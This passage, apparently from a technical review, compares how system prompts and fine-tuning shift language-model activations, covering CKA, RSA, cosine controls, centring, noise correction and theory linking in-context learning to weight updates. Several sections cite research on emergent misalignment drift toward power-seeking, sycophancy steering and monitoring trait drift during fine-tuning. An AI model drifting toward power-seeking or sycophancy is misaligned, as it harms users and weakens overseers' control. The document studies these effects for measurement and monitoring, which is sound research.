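To calculate it, put the activations from one condition in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. Subtract the mean from each column, then take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives a square table K, in which each entry shows how similar two inputs are. Do the same for the other condition to get a table L. Then

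CKA = (sum of K_ij L_ij) / (√(sum of K_ij²) × √(sum of L_ij²)).

This is the cosine between the two centred tables (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025), and it ranges from 0 to 1.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) derives which changes to the activations leave CKA the same. Centring removes any constant shift, dividing by the sizes of the tables removes any uniform scaling, and rotating the activations doesn't change their dot products. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) contrasts this with canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that stays the same even under such stretching.

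Ignoring rotations is sensible for two separately trained networks, because coordinate 7 in one has no connection with coordinate 7 in the other. But a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy of the same model share their coordinates. If fine-tuning rotated the flattery direction, CKA could stay at 1 even though the original v no longer measured flattery.

The constant shift is a bigger problem. Suppose an intervention adds the same vector b to the activation for every input. The mean also moves by b, so centring gives

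(x + b) − (mean + b) = x − mean.

The tables before and after adding b are identical, so CKA is exactly 1, however long b is. If b is a flattery direction strong enough to make every answer fawning, CKA at that layer is still 1. If a prompt adds b and training adds −b, the CKA between the prompted and the trained model is also 1. P and F are averages over inputs, which CKA removes. Later layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly, so a constant shift can still lower CKA in those layers.

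Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a closely related method, measures how different the activations are for every pair of inputs in each condition, then correlates the two lists of differences, often by rank. A constant shift again drops out if the differences are ordinary distances, because x + b and y + b are as far apart as x and y, but it does not drop out if they are one minus the cosine of the raw activations. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), RSA discards more than CKA does, because it also removes each input's similarity with itself and the average similarity between different inputs.

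The 134-trait project's correlation of 0.705 between prompted shifts and weight changes works the same way, with traits in place of inputs. The correlation would be just as high if training had rotated every trait's shift by the same 90 degrees, so it does not show that a flattery prompt and a flattery adapter move activations in the same direction.

### How much a constant shift can do

Ignoring a constant shift often means ignoring the largest part of what a prompt does. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* compares pairs of prompts, such as one that asks for the topic of a story and one that asks for its emotion. For each pair, the researchers fitted five increasingly flexible maps from the activations under one prompt to those under the other. The simplest adds the same vector to every activation. The others successively allow rotation and uniform scaling, separate scaling of each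 axis, any linear mixing of the coordinates, and nonlinear changes. On new inputs, the constant vector explained more of the change in activations than any single later step added.

The researchers also tested how the maps affect the model's behaviour. They ran the model with the first prompt, replaced the activation at the last prompt token in one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. Adding the constant vector alone moved the answers substantially towards those for the second prompt, although it left the RSA ranking of distances unchanged. Each more flexible map brought the answers closer still, but only the maps that mix coordinates came close to reproducing the arrangement of inputs under the second prompt. CKA and RSA therefore measure part of a prompt's effect but leave out the largest part.

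Training also seems to shift activations in largely the same direction for every input, even when it could vary the shift by input. Gröger and colleagues tested a "shift adapter", which learns one constant shift per task, on 17 tasks and 18 models. On models that had not yet had instruction training, it scored 0.748, compared with 0.743 for a LoRA adapter, 0.707 for full fine-tuning and 0.592 with no adaptation. In the main comparison, the LoRA adapter's average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the shift adapter, compared with 0.06 for a random, untrained LoRA.

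### Reading two CKA studies

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to compare 20 system prompts in 17 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each query, they compared the activations with and without the system prompt, using the query's tokens as the rows of the table, and then averaged CKA over 100 queries. They counted a layer as affected if its average CKA was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona affected 50.3% of layers on average, and prompts about format affected 44.5%. Safety instructions affected 7.3%, close to the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as a short welcome to the task.

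They conclude that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply. CKA is poorly suited to showing this, because if a safety prompt added the same vector to every token of the query, their definition would count no layer as affected. Another of their experiments suggests that something like this happens. They trained a classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the difference between the activations with and without it. It was right 97.8% of the time on average, where chance is 21%, and at least 85% at every layer, including those where CKA was close to 1. So the prompts do shift the activations at those layers, in ways specific to their type.

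Usama and Chang tested whether the layers with low CKA matter by replacing their activations with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than replacing the least affected layers did. However, they measured the change as the proportion of code in answers to ten coding questions, so the result is evidence about prompts that change the format of an answer, but not about whether a constant shift can make a model refuse.

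They also found that restrictive safety prompts and a prompt that removed all restrictions had almost the same CKA profile across layers, with a mean correlation of 0.997. They take this to mean that the prompts use the same computational pathways. But a prompt that adds b and one that adds −b would both leave CKA at 1, so prompts with opposite effects can have matching profiles.

In this study, models in which prompts affected more layers, as measured by CKA, also gave more varied answers across prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. But the correlation between CKA and cosine similarity was only 0.03, so the two were measuring different things.

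In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning directly. They turned three models into "experts" in six areas, including numerical, spatial and social thinking, with either a system prompt or a LoRA adapter. They measured the distance between the six experts as one minus their average pairwise CKA on the same stories. The fine-tuned experts were 1.4 to 6.8 times as far apart as the prompted ones.

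The study shows that fine-tuning changed the arrangement of the passages more than prompting did, but not that it moved activations further. Each prompted expert had the same system prompt for every passage, so the average effect of that prompt dropped out of the comparison, as did the average effect of each adapter. The average shifts could still have been equally long, as they were on response tokens in Qwen3.5-4B.

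Greater separation did not make the experts better either. Sourati and colleagues used the experts' activations to predict brain activity in people listening to or reading the same text, and checked whether each expert's predictions were best in the matching brain regions. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning was consistently better at this. Adapters trained on superficial style changes, such as pirate English, were further apart than the prompted experts at every layer.

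### Normalising by length

The length of a shift is hard to interpret without the length of the activation it changes. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually grow with depth. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B. The distance between their average activations was below 1 in most layers but rose to over 12 in the last five, while CKA fell only from above 0.98 to about 0.94. Larger activations may explain part of the increase in distance, since activations in both models grew sharply in the last fifth of the layers.

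Dividing the length of the shift by the length of the original activation h makes layers easier to compare. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* uses the square of this ratio, which was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 in the last ones. This means the change of prompt moved the activations by 1% to 10% of their length in early layers and by 32% to 100% in the last ones. The relative size of the shift varies with depth, so a raw cosine means different things at different layers. If two shifts are each at most 10% as long as h, the cosine between the shifted activations is at least 0.98. If they are as long as h, it can be 0 or lower.

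Before the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Some versions also subtract the average of the coordinates first. If the activation h is (10, 0), a shift of (5, 0) makes it longer without changing its direction, so rescaling cancels the shift. A shift of (0, 5) is just as long but turns the activation by 27 degrees, and that change reaches the next layer.

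Researchers can therefore also calculate P and F from the normalised activations, which are closer to what the next layer uses. But this loses some information, because a shift along h stays in the residual stream and makes later layers' additions relatively smaller.

### A few very large coordinates

In many transformers, a few coordinates in the residual stream are far larger than the rest and can almost entirely determine a cosine. Suppose one of 2,560 coordinates has the value 100 in both conditions, while the other 2,559 have values of 1 or −1 that are unrelated between the conditions. The large coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product and the others contribute about 0. Each squared length is 10,000 + 2,559, so the cosine is about 0.80 even though all but one of the coordinates are unrelated.

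Subtracting the baseline doesn't necessarily help. If both interventions change every coordinate by a tenth of its size, but only the large coordinate changes in the same direction under both, the cosine between the shifts is again 0.80. CKA has the same weakness, since *Contravariance Theory* shows that unequal scaling and duplicated coordinates both affect it. A simple check is to leave out the few coordinates that contribute most to the dot product and recalculate the cosine. If the cosine drops sharply, the agreement depended on those coordinates. They may still matter to the model's behaviour, so both values should be reported.

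### Choosing a different inner product

A more systematic reply is to change the dot product itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that subtracting two averages does not require any notion of angle. P, F and v therefore exist without one, but their cosines depend on a choice. The ordinary dot product gives every coordinate equal weight. A more general version is

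⟨P, F⟩ = PᵀMF,

where M is a matrix that sets the weights. The cosine then uses this product for the lengths as well.

Whitening sets M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of ordinary activations. The covariance matrix measures how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. For example, suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has a spread of 10 and the second a spread of 1. The shifts (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its spread turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

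Whitening multiplies a coordinate with a spread of 0.01 by 100, so tiny and perhaps meaningless differences may dominate the result. It also needs a lot of data. With one activation for each of 64 questions, the 2,560-by-2,560 covariance matrix has a rank of at most 63, so it has no inverse.

Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, which instead bases M on the model's output. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. If we doubled the first coordinate of every activation and halved the first coordinate of every token vector, all the scores would stay the same but the angles between activations would change. The model's behaviour therefore does not determine which angles are right.

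Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes. In practice, the matrix M that defines this inner product is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors, as in the formula in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024).

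That formula compares directions among token vectors. For shifts in the final activation, the corresponding M is the covariance matrix itself. The dot product of P with a token's vector is the amount by which P changes that token's score, so PᵀMF is the covariance, across the whole vocabulary, between the score changes that P and F cause. The causal cosine is the correlation between those changes. It equals 1 if the prompt and the training raise and lower the same tokens in the same proportions, even when the ordinary cosine is low.

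This interpretation holds only at the end of the network. Most comparisons use a middle layer, where the remaining layers transform the shift before it affects any token. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits the causal inner product with uniting three definitions of a linear concept, but finds that much of the research assumes linearity to justify its probes and steering vectors. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tries whitening and a Fisher metric, which measures a small step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, but describes this work as preliminary. Since there is no agreed replacement, it makes sense to report the ordinary cosine and check whether the conclusion holds under at least one alternative.

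### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prompt and the training shift activations in the same direction, on average? | cos(P, F) | The lengths of the shifts, and whether either contains the trait |
| Do they do the same thing to each question? | Cosine for each question, then averaged | The lengths of the shifts, and how well the average effects agree |
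| How much of a shift is the trait? | Cosine of the shift with v | The length of the shift, and what the rest of it does |
| How far does a shift go towards the trait? | Projection on v | Everything at right angles to v |
| How much of the prompt's shift does the training reproduce? | (F · P) / \|P\|², with the length ratio and the cosine | Everything the training does at right angles to P |
| Does the prompt bring the model closer to the trained one? | Raw cosine with the prompt, compared with the raw cosine without it | Most differences between the shifts, if h is long |
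| Are the inputs arranged in the same way? | CKA | Constant shifts, rotations and uniform scaling |
| Are the same pairs of inputs closest together? | RSA with distances, compared by rank | Constant shifts, rotations, uniform scaling and the exact distances |
| Do two shifts in the final activation favour the same tokens? | Causal cosine | The lengths of the shifts, and what happens in earlier layers |

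## Shared components, noise and chance agreement

In Qwen3.5-4B, a prompt and an adapter with the same trait typically had a cosine of 0.60. Whether that is high depends on what else could have produced it. Two random directions would almost never have a cosine this high, but prompts and adapters for different traits averaged 0.34.

### Random directions

The cosine between two random vectors with d entries averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Rotating the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scaling the second vector to length 1, makes the cosine equal to the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine's standard deviation is 0.033 for d = 896, a size found in small models, and 0.020 for the 2,560 entries in Qwen3.5-4B.

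By this standard, 0.60 is 30 standard deviations above chance. But 0.34, the value for a prompt for boldness and an adapter for neatness, is 17 standard deviations above chance, so the same test would indicate a very strong match between those two as well.

The test is too easy because real shifts vary mostly in a few directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction, two unrelated shifts typically have a cosine of about

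√(sum of λᵢ²) / (sum of λᵢ),

positive or negative. This equals 1/√d only if all d variances are equal. If ten directions share all the variance equally, it is 1/√10, or 0.32, however long the vectors are.

*What the adapters do to activations* reports that five directions taken from the prompts' shifts accounted for 41% of the variance of the adapters' shifts, compared with 0.2% for five random directions. Even if the 41% is spread evenly over the five directions, they are enough to raise the typical cosine between unrelated shifts to about 0.18, nine times the value for random vectors.

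### Matched random edits

A better random control uses directions in which the model's activations vary. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of random direction in Qwen3-14B, 320 of each, with a real direction by calculating their cosines. The real direction was built from paired examples to reduce sycophancy.

| Random direction | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of cosines of at least 0.5 |
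|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight main directions of the activations | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Average of the same paired differences, each with a random sign | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The third kind is a label shuffle, which reverses each pair at random. This removes the trait only on average, because the resulting direction is as likely to point away from the trait as towards it. If every pair has the same difference, d, the shuffled average is a multiple of d, so its cosine with the real direction is 1 or −1 unless the differences cancel completely. Using more pairs doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the leftover part along d and the rest of the shuffled average at the same rate, and the cosine ignores length. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines between the shuffled directions and the real one.

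This also affects how to interpret steering controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), real directions changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while shuffled-label directions had an average effect near zero. Random signs would produce an average near zero even if many individual directions were close to the real one, because positive and negative effects would cancel, so the spread of the effects matters too.

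Random edits also need to be as strong as the edit they are compared with. Luo and colleagues scaled every direction so that it changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Directions at nearly a right angle to the real one still had 26% of its effect on sycophancy, so disturbing the model in almost any way had some effect. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. A direction with only a modest cosine to the real one can therefore change behaviour a lot, although these figures come from one behaviour at one layer and pool the three kinds of direction.

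### What 24 trained models had in common

Comparing different traits is a much harder test than comparing random directions, because it reveals shifts common to all prompts or all training runs. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* shows how large this shared component can be. It compared the shifts of 24 trait-trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base over 50 neutral prompts at layer 31, and the 276 pairwise cosines ranged from 0.09 to 0.84.

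A common drift axis carried about 52% of each shift's length, so two shifts that shared nothing else would have a cosine of 0.52², or 0.27 (0.52 if the 52% refers to squared length). A cosine of 0.3 between two of these models' shifts could therefore come entirely from the models having had the same kind of training.

After the researchers removed the shared axis, the directions for traits with opposite behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits (p = 0.68). They had only one training run per trait, so they could have missed a weak opposition.

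The type of training may also matter. These models learned by imitating examples of a trait. The adapters in the 134-trait project were first trained on pairs of responses, with a preferred response and a rejected one from a character with the opposite trait. According to *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), the resulting weight changes had an average cosine of 0.24 for traits at the same end of a personality dimension and −0.08 for traits at opposite ends. In a second stage, the models were trained to imitate their own transcripts, which gave opposite traits a cosine of 0.12. This fits the idea that imitation alone does little to separate opposite traits, though weight changes may not behave like activation shifts.

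A similar shared axis appears in other models. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked four models along seven trait directions while training them on datasets that ranged from harmless maths problems to dangerous medical advice. One axis explained 78.6% of the variance in how the models drifted. A single axis can explain much of the variance by chance, because each run is described by only seven numbers and the trait directions overlap, but the figure for random drifts of the same length would exceed about 54.5% only one time in twenty. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on maths and on medical advice moved activations in almost exactly the same direction within this seven-trait space, but by different distances.

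### Neutral and shuffled training data

Researchers can investigate where a shared component comes from by training on data that should not teach any trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* did this with three neutral datasets for each of three models and measured the effect on behaviour. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training lowered the standardised score for caring about the user by 0.34, while training on other traits lowered it by 0.99 on average. Claims to be sentient rose by 0.15 with neutral training and by 0.72 with training on other traits.

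Neutral training therefore changed these behaviours in the same direction as trait training, but much less. Subtracting the shift it caused would probably leave part of the shared component. The neutral data should also come from the same source as the trait data, because a different writer would introduce its own drift. When the researchers trained a Llama model on neutral answers from three other models, its behaviour moved towards that of whichever model wrote the answers, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.90. An adapter with random weights is an even weaker control because it has not been trained.

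For prompts, the equivalent control is a neutral system prompt. If its shift has a cosine of 0.5 with the flattery adapter's shift, a cosine of 0.6 for the flattery prompt is only weak evidence that the prompt and the adapter share an effect specific to flattery.

Shuffled data keep the original text but change what the model can learn from it. The 134-trait project trained two sets of 100 adapters on such data. As *The null control arms* describes, the project made the first set's data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in half of each trait's pairs, without changing the prompts, documents or training settings. For the second set, it kept each dataset intact but assigned it to another trait's name.

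The first control left no coherent preference to learn, and factor analysis detected no structure in its weight changes. The second produced rich structure, but that structure agreed with the trait names no better than chance. Personality in weight space reports in *Geometry* that 11 of the main components in the real weight changes stood out against the first control and none against the second. Coherent data of any kind thus produce a few strong components, and finding them does not show whether the trait names are right.

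Swapping the names in a comparison between prompts and training runs needs no extra training, because pairing the prompt for one trait with the adapter for another has the same effect. The project obtained its 0.34 this way.

### Centring

Centring subtracts the average prompt shift from each prompt shift and the average fine-tuning shift from each fine-tuning shift, which leaves the part of each shift that is specific to its trait.

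The own-trait and cross-trait cosines already contain half of the centred result. Let p_t and f_t be the prompt and fine-tuning shifts for trait t, each scaled to length 1, and let p̄ and f̄ be their averages over n traits. Write O for the average own-trait cosine and C for the average cross-trait cosine. The average dot product after centring is

mean of (p_t − p̄) · (f_t − f̄) = O − p̄ · f̄.

The last term is the average of all n² dot products between the two sets, of which n are own-trait and n(n − 1) are cross-trait. So

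p̄ · f̄ = O/n + C(n − 1)/n,

and therefore

mean of (p_t − p̄) · (f_t − f̄) = (O − C) × (n − 1)/n.

For the 134 traits, this is (0.601 − 0.337) × 133/134 = 0.262. It is only the numerator of the centred cosine, because centring has also made the shifts shorter. The average squared length of p_t − p̄ is 1 − a, where a = |p̄|² is the prompts' shared share. With b = |f̄|² for the training runs,

centred cosine = (O − C) × (n − 1)/n ÷ √((1 − a)(1 − b)).

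This pools all the traits, so it can differ slightly from an average of separate centred cosines. The shared fraction a is close to the average cosine between the shifts from two different prompts, and b is close to the average cosine between the shifts from two different training runs.

The centred cosine depends heavily on these shares. It is 0.40 if a and b are both 0.34, 0.66 if both are 0.6, and 0.87 if both are 0.7. The same 0.60 and 0.34 are therefore consistent with either moderate or very close agreement about the individual traits. The centred cosine cannot be below 0.40, because √(ab) must be at least p̄ · f̄, which is 0.339, and so the denominator is at most 0.661.

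The shares must come from the set of traits being compared. *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16*, a page on 16 of the project's traits, reports a cosine of around 0.8 between any two raw shifts. The two sets of 134 shifts cannot both have an average cosine that high, because the denominator would then be 0.2 and the centred cosine would exceed 1.

Centring can reverse a conclusion. The same page describes tests in which the project combined an adapter for one trait with a prompt for an opposing one, such as a disorganised adapter with an organised prompt. In the raw shifts, the combined model was closer to the prompt than to the adapter in 16 of 22 conflicts, which suggested that prompts usually override training. After the researchers removed the shared components, this was true in only 8 of 22, because the raw comparison had mostly measured the effect of having any persona at all.

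Centring also pushes shifts towards opposite directions when there are few traits. Centred shifts add up to zero, so with only two traits they are exact opposites, even if the original shifts were almost identical. With 24 traits and centred shifts of roughly equal length, the average cosine between different shifts is about −1/23, or −0.04. A test of whether two traits are opposites should therefore compare their cosine with those of other centred pairs, as the study of 24 models did, rather than with zero.

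### When the shared component is the signal

Subtracting the average is a mistake if the average contains the effect of interest. Suppose a researcher compares flattery with friendliness, warmth and eagerness to please. These traits have a lot in common, and subtracting their average removes what they share. A set that also included candid traits would keep more of the difference between flattery and candour.

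The shared component can also be important in itself. The common axis that Nghiem and colleagues found corresponds mainly to lower harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. If a researcher trained ten models on ten kinds of harmful advice, centring the shifts might remove much of the emergent misalignment from the comparison.

In the second training stage of the 134-trait project, all the adapters shared one direction. *Stage two* of Personality in weight space reports that their mean cosine with this direction was 0.389 and that it held 15.1% of their squared length (the square of the cosine). Adding the direction to the original model's weights raised the share of first-person, in-character answers from 0 to 46%. Centring would discard this effect because every adapter has it.

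Persona prompts may have a similar shared effect if they all move the model away from its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* found that such movement predicts when a model will behave in harmful or bizarre ways, and that keeping activations within a fixed region along the axis can prevent this behaviour.

The raw cosine is therefore suited to testing whether a prompt and a training run have similar overall effects, and the centred cosine to testing whether their effects specific to a particular trait are similar. Subtracting the shift from neutral training is a compromise, because it removes the effects of training in general but keeps what the traits have in common. Deleting all movement along the shared axis is more drastic, because it also removes any trait-specific movement along that axis.

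### Correcting for noise

A finite set of questions gives only an estimate of each shift. Errors in the estimates usually lower the cosine, because errors in unrelated directions make the estimated shifts longer without adding to their dot product.

Split-half reliability, the cosine between shifts calculated from the two halves of the questions, measures this. If the true shift has squared length S² and each half adds an unrelated error with squared length E², the half-to-half cosine is about

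r = S² / (S² + E²).

Averaging the two halves cuts the squared error to E²/2, so the reliability of the full set is

R = S² / (S² + E²/2) = 2r / (1 + r).

Qwen3.5-4B's half-to-half cosine of 0.961 gives an R of 1.922/1.961, or 0.98. If the errors in the prompt shift and the fine-tuning shift are also unrelated, the observed cosine is the true one multiplied by √(R_P × R_F). The prompt shifts were about as reliable as the adapters' shifts, so correcting for noise raises an observed cosine of 0.60 only to 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, and noise explains almost none of the gap between 0.60 and 1.

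Noise makes up a larger share of a shift after centring. If 60% of a shift's squared length is shared and 2% is error, removing the shared part raises the error to 5% of what remains. Centred shifts therefore need their own split-half check.

An error in the baseline can also raise the cosine, because both shifts subtract the same baseline. Suppose neither the prompt nor the training has any effect, and the three average activations differ only through independent errors: e₁ with the prompt, e₂ after training and e₀ in the baseline. The shifts are then e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₀. If the errors are equally long, the dot product is about |e₀|² and each shift has a squared length of about 2|e₀|², so the cosine is about 0.5 even though neither intervention has an effect.

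Split-half reliability reveals this problem, because the halves have different errors and their cosine would be near 0. When R is 0.98, errors make up about 2% of each shift's squared length and can add at most about 0.02 to the cosine. For less reliable shifts, the researcher can calculate P from one half of the questions and F from the other, so the two share no baseline answers.

The two halves still come from the same trained adapter, so comparing them doesn't measure how the shift would change if the researcher repeated the training. The 134-trait project retrained 40 adapters on the same data from a different random starting point. The weight changes for the same trait had a cosine of only 0.018 between the two runs, yet every retrained adapter was closer to its original than to any of the other 133. The cosine is low mostly because each LoRA adapter here can write to or read from only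 a limited set of directions. Two random sets of 64 directions among 2,560 overlap by 64/2,560, or 0.025, and 0.018 is high relative to that ceiling. Activation shifts may agree far better between runs, but the researcher would have to retrain the adapters to measure by how much.

### Reporting a cosine

1. Choose the layer, tokens, questions and traits before looking at the results. Give the average own-trait cosine and the ratio of the shifts' lengths.
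2. Give the average cross-trait cosine from the same measurements, and how often the matching adapter is the closest one to a prompt or the reverse. In Qwen3.5-4B the own-trait match ranked first for 43 of 134 traits, where chance is one.
3. Repeat the comparison with neutral prompts and with neutral training data from the same source as the trait data. If the trait direction comes from labelled pairs, also shuffle the labels and report how close the shuffled directions are to the real one.
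4. Give the centred cosine with both shared shares, and say exactly what was subtracted. The project's correlation between prompted shifts and weight changes is 0.705 or 0.737, depending on whether the researchers also centred the weights.
5. Give the split-half reliability before and after centring. Report any noise-corrected cosine beside the observed one.
6. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole traits and questions. The 276 cosines among 24 models are not 276 independent results, because each model appears in 23 of them. Retrain at least some of the models from a new random start.
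7. If a shuffle test supplies a p-value, state the number of shuffles. With 2,000, the smallest possible value is 1/2,001, or 0.0005, however strong the agreement.

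## When a prompt is equivalent to a change in the weights

Controls can show that a prompt and a training run have more similar effects than expected by chance, but they don't explain why text placed before a question should act like a change in the weights. Theoretical work since 2022 offers some reasons, showing that a weight change can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly for one input and that a single fixed change can sometimes approximate that effect for many inputs.

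### Attention over examples as a gradient step

The first argument starts with ordinary training. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. When gradient descent trains the layer on an example x₁, each weight changes in proportion to its input and to the error at its output, so the update is a column times a row, e₁x₁ᵀ. Here e₁ is the error signal, which already includes the learning rate. After n examples, the total change is

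ΔW = e₁x₁ᵀ + … + eₙxₙᵀ,

and its effect on a new input x is

ΔW x = e₁(x₁ · x) + … + eₙ(xₙ · x).

The trained layer thus adds up the error signals from its examples, weighting each by how similar the example is to the new input.

Attention computes a similar sum. It gives each earlier token a key vector k and a value vector v, and gives the current token a query vector q. It then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches q. Linear attention, the simplest version, uses the dot product k · q as the weight, so the examples in a prompt contribute

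v₁(k₁ · q) + … + vₙ(kₙ · q) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ) q.

The bracket is a matrix that depends on the examples but not on q. Putting the examples in the prompt has the same effect as adding this matrix to the weights, and the same update applies to every question, as in fine-tuning. The keys act as training inputs and the values as error signals. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun et al., 2022) therefore describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and reports some measured agreement between the two in small GPT models.

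The argument relies on several simplifications. Dai and colleagues leave out the softmax, which in real attention exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. With the softmax, a closely matching example reduces the weight on the other examples and on the question's own tokens. They also compare in-context learning with an unusual kind of fine-tuning, which changes only the matrices that produce keys and values and takes one step per example.

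A deeper problem is that the value vectors need not be error signals. In training, the error signal falls to zero once the layer's prediction is right. An example's value vector doesn't tend to shrink in this way, because attention computes it from the example's activation without comparing a prediction with an answer.

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Brewing Knowledge in Context*, describe an extension to softmax attention that rewrites the exponential of k · q as the dot product of two much longer, possibly infinite vectors, so that attention again matches one gradient step on a linear layer. But the sum in the softmax depends on q, so the size of the step varies between questions. Li and colleagues also object that this account takes the initial weights from the question's tokens and the training signal from the examples. They swap the roles, so that the examples set the initial weights and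 the question's tokens supply the gradient. Both interpretations fit the same formula, because it is a sum of two parts and either can come first, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the examples train anything.

Attention with suitable weights can carry out a gradient step. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction for linear attention. For example, suppose a model predicts y as ωx, with ω = 1, and the prompt contains one example, x = 2 and y = 6. The prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. One gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises ω by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.8. For a new x of 3, the prediction becomes 1.8 × 3 = 5.4.

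Attention can produce the same answer without training if the example has the key −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 and the value (2, 6). The example's attention score for the new input is −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, so attention adds −0.6 × (2, 6) = (−1.2, −3.6) to the new input's vector, (3, 0), which gives (1.8, −3.6). The next layer has weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts the second number from the first and gets 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4. This layer also supplies the error missing from the attention score, because applying it to the value (2, 6) gives the prediction minus the answer, 2 − 6 = −4. The construction proves that attention can perform gradient descent, but not that language models learn such weights.

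### An exact update for one token

The main theorem of Dherin and colleagues makes no assumption about how attention works. It concerns a transformer block, in which the output of attention goes into a feed-forward part, or MLP, that begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. For one token, let a be the attention output without the prompt and a_C the output with it, and write δ = a_C − a. Then the MLP gives the same output without the prompt if W changes by

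ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|².

To see why, multiply this by a. Since aᵀa = |a|², the result is Wδ, so

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = Wa_C.

The rest of the MLP receives exactly the numbers it would have received with the prompt. The update has rank one, which means it is a single column times a single row. Many other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

Here is an example with two coordinates, using a semicolon to separate the rows of a matrix. Let W = [1 0; 1 2] and a = (1, 1), and suppose the prompt moves the attention output to a_C = (3, 1). Then δ = (2, 0), Wδ = (2, 2) and |a|² = 2, so

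ΔW = (2, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ / 2 = [1 1; 1 1].

The new matrix is [2 1; 2 3], which turns (1, 1) into (3, 5). The original matrix turns (3, 1) into the same vector.

Suppose a second token has activation a = (1, −1) and the prompt shifts it by the same δ. The first update has no effect on this token, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. The theorem gives a different update for it, [1 −1; 1 −1]. A fine-tuned model uses one set of weights for every token, so the theorem does not show that a prompt is equivalent to a fine-tuned model.

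A fixed matrix can sometimes match the prompt's effect on several tokens. Here the sum of the two updates, [2 0; 2 0], is right for both. But for a third token with a = (−1, 0) and the same shift, it adds (−2, −2) where the prompt would add (2, 2). In general, if activations have d entries, one matrix can match the prompt on any d linearly independent activations. It can match the prompt on every activation only if the required change is a linear function of the activation. In this example the required change is constant, so matching it everywhere takes an added vector instead of a matrix.

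### Extending the result to real models

In real transformers, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding δ to the bias vector that the MLP adds to its output. A prompt is therefore equivalent to adding a rank-one matrix to the weights and a vector to the bias, and this vector resembles a steering vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to blocks with layer normalisation by replacing a_C and a with the full MLP input with and without the prompt, respectively. Each token position still gets its own update.

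Gemma and Llama have no bias vectors, so they need a different construction. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) change the MLP's two input matrices in Gemma and a vector that scales the MLP's output. They update the layers in order, so that the activation after each block matches the activation with the prompt before they calculate the next update.

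They tested the theorem on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The equivalence needs a new set of weights for each token, so at every step they calculated weights that incorporated the prompt and all the text so far. With 32-bit numbers, the updated model always chose the same token as the prompted one. With less precise 16-bit numbers, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable version of the update restored it to 100%.

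This equivalence reveals little about learning, because the formula holds for any prompt, even in a model with random weights, and for any layer that combines a token with its context. When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that is poor at in-context learning, the formula still applied, but the updates didn't settle as the prompt grew longer. They also show that the successive updates from a growing prompt have the form of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written in this form. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise caution that the existence of an equivalent update doesn't mean that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

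### One fixed update for many questions

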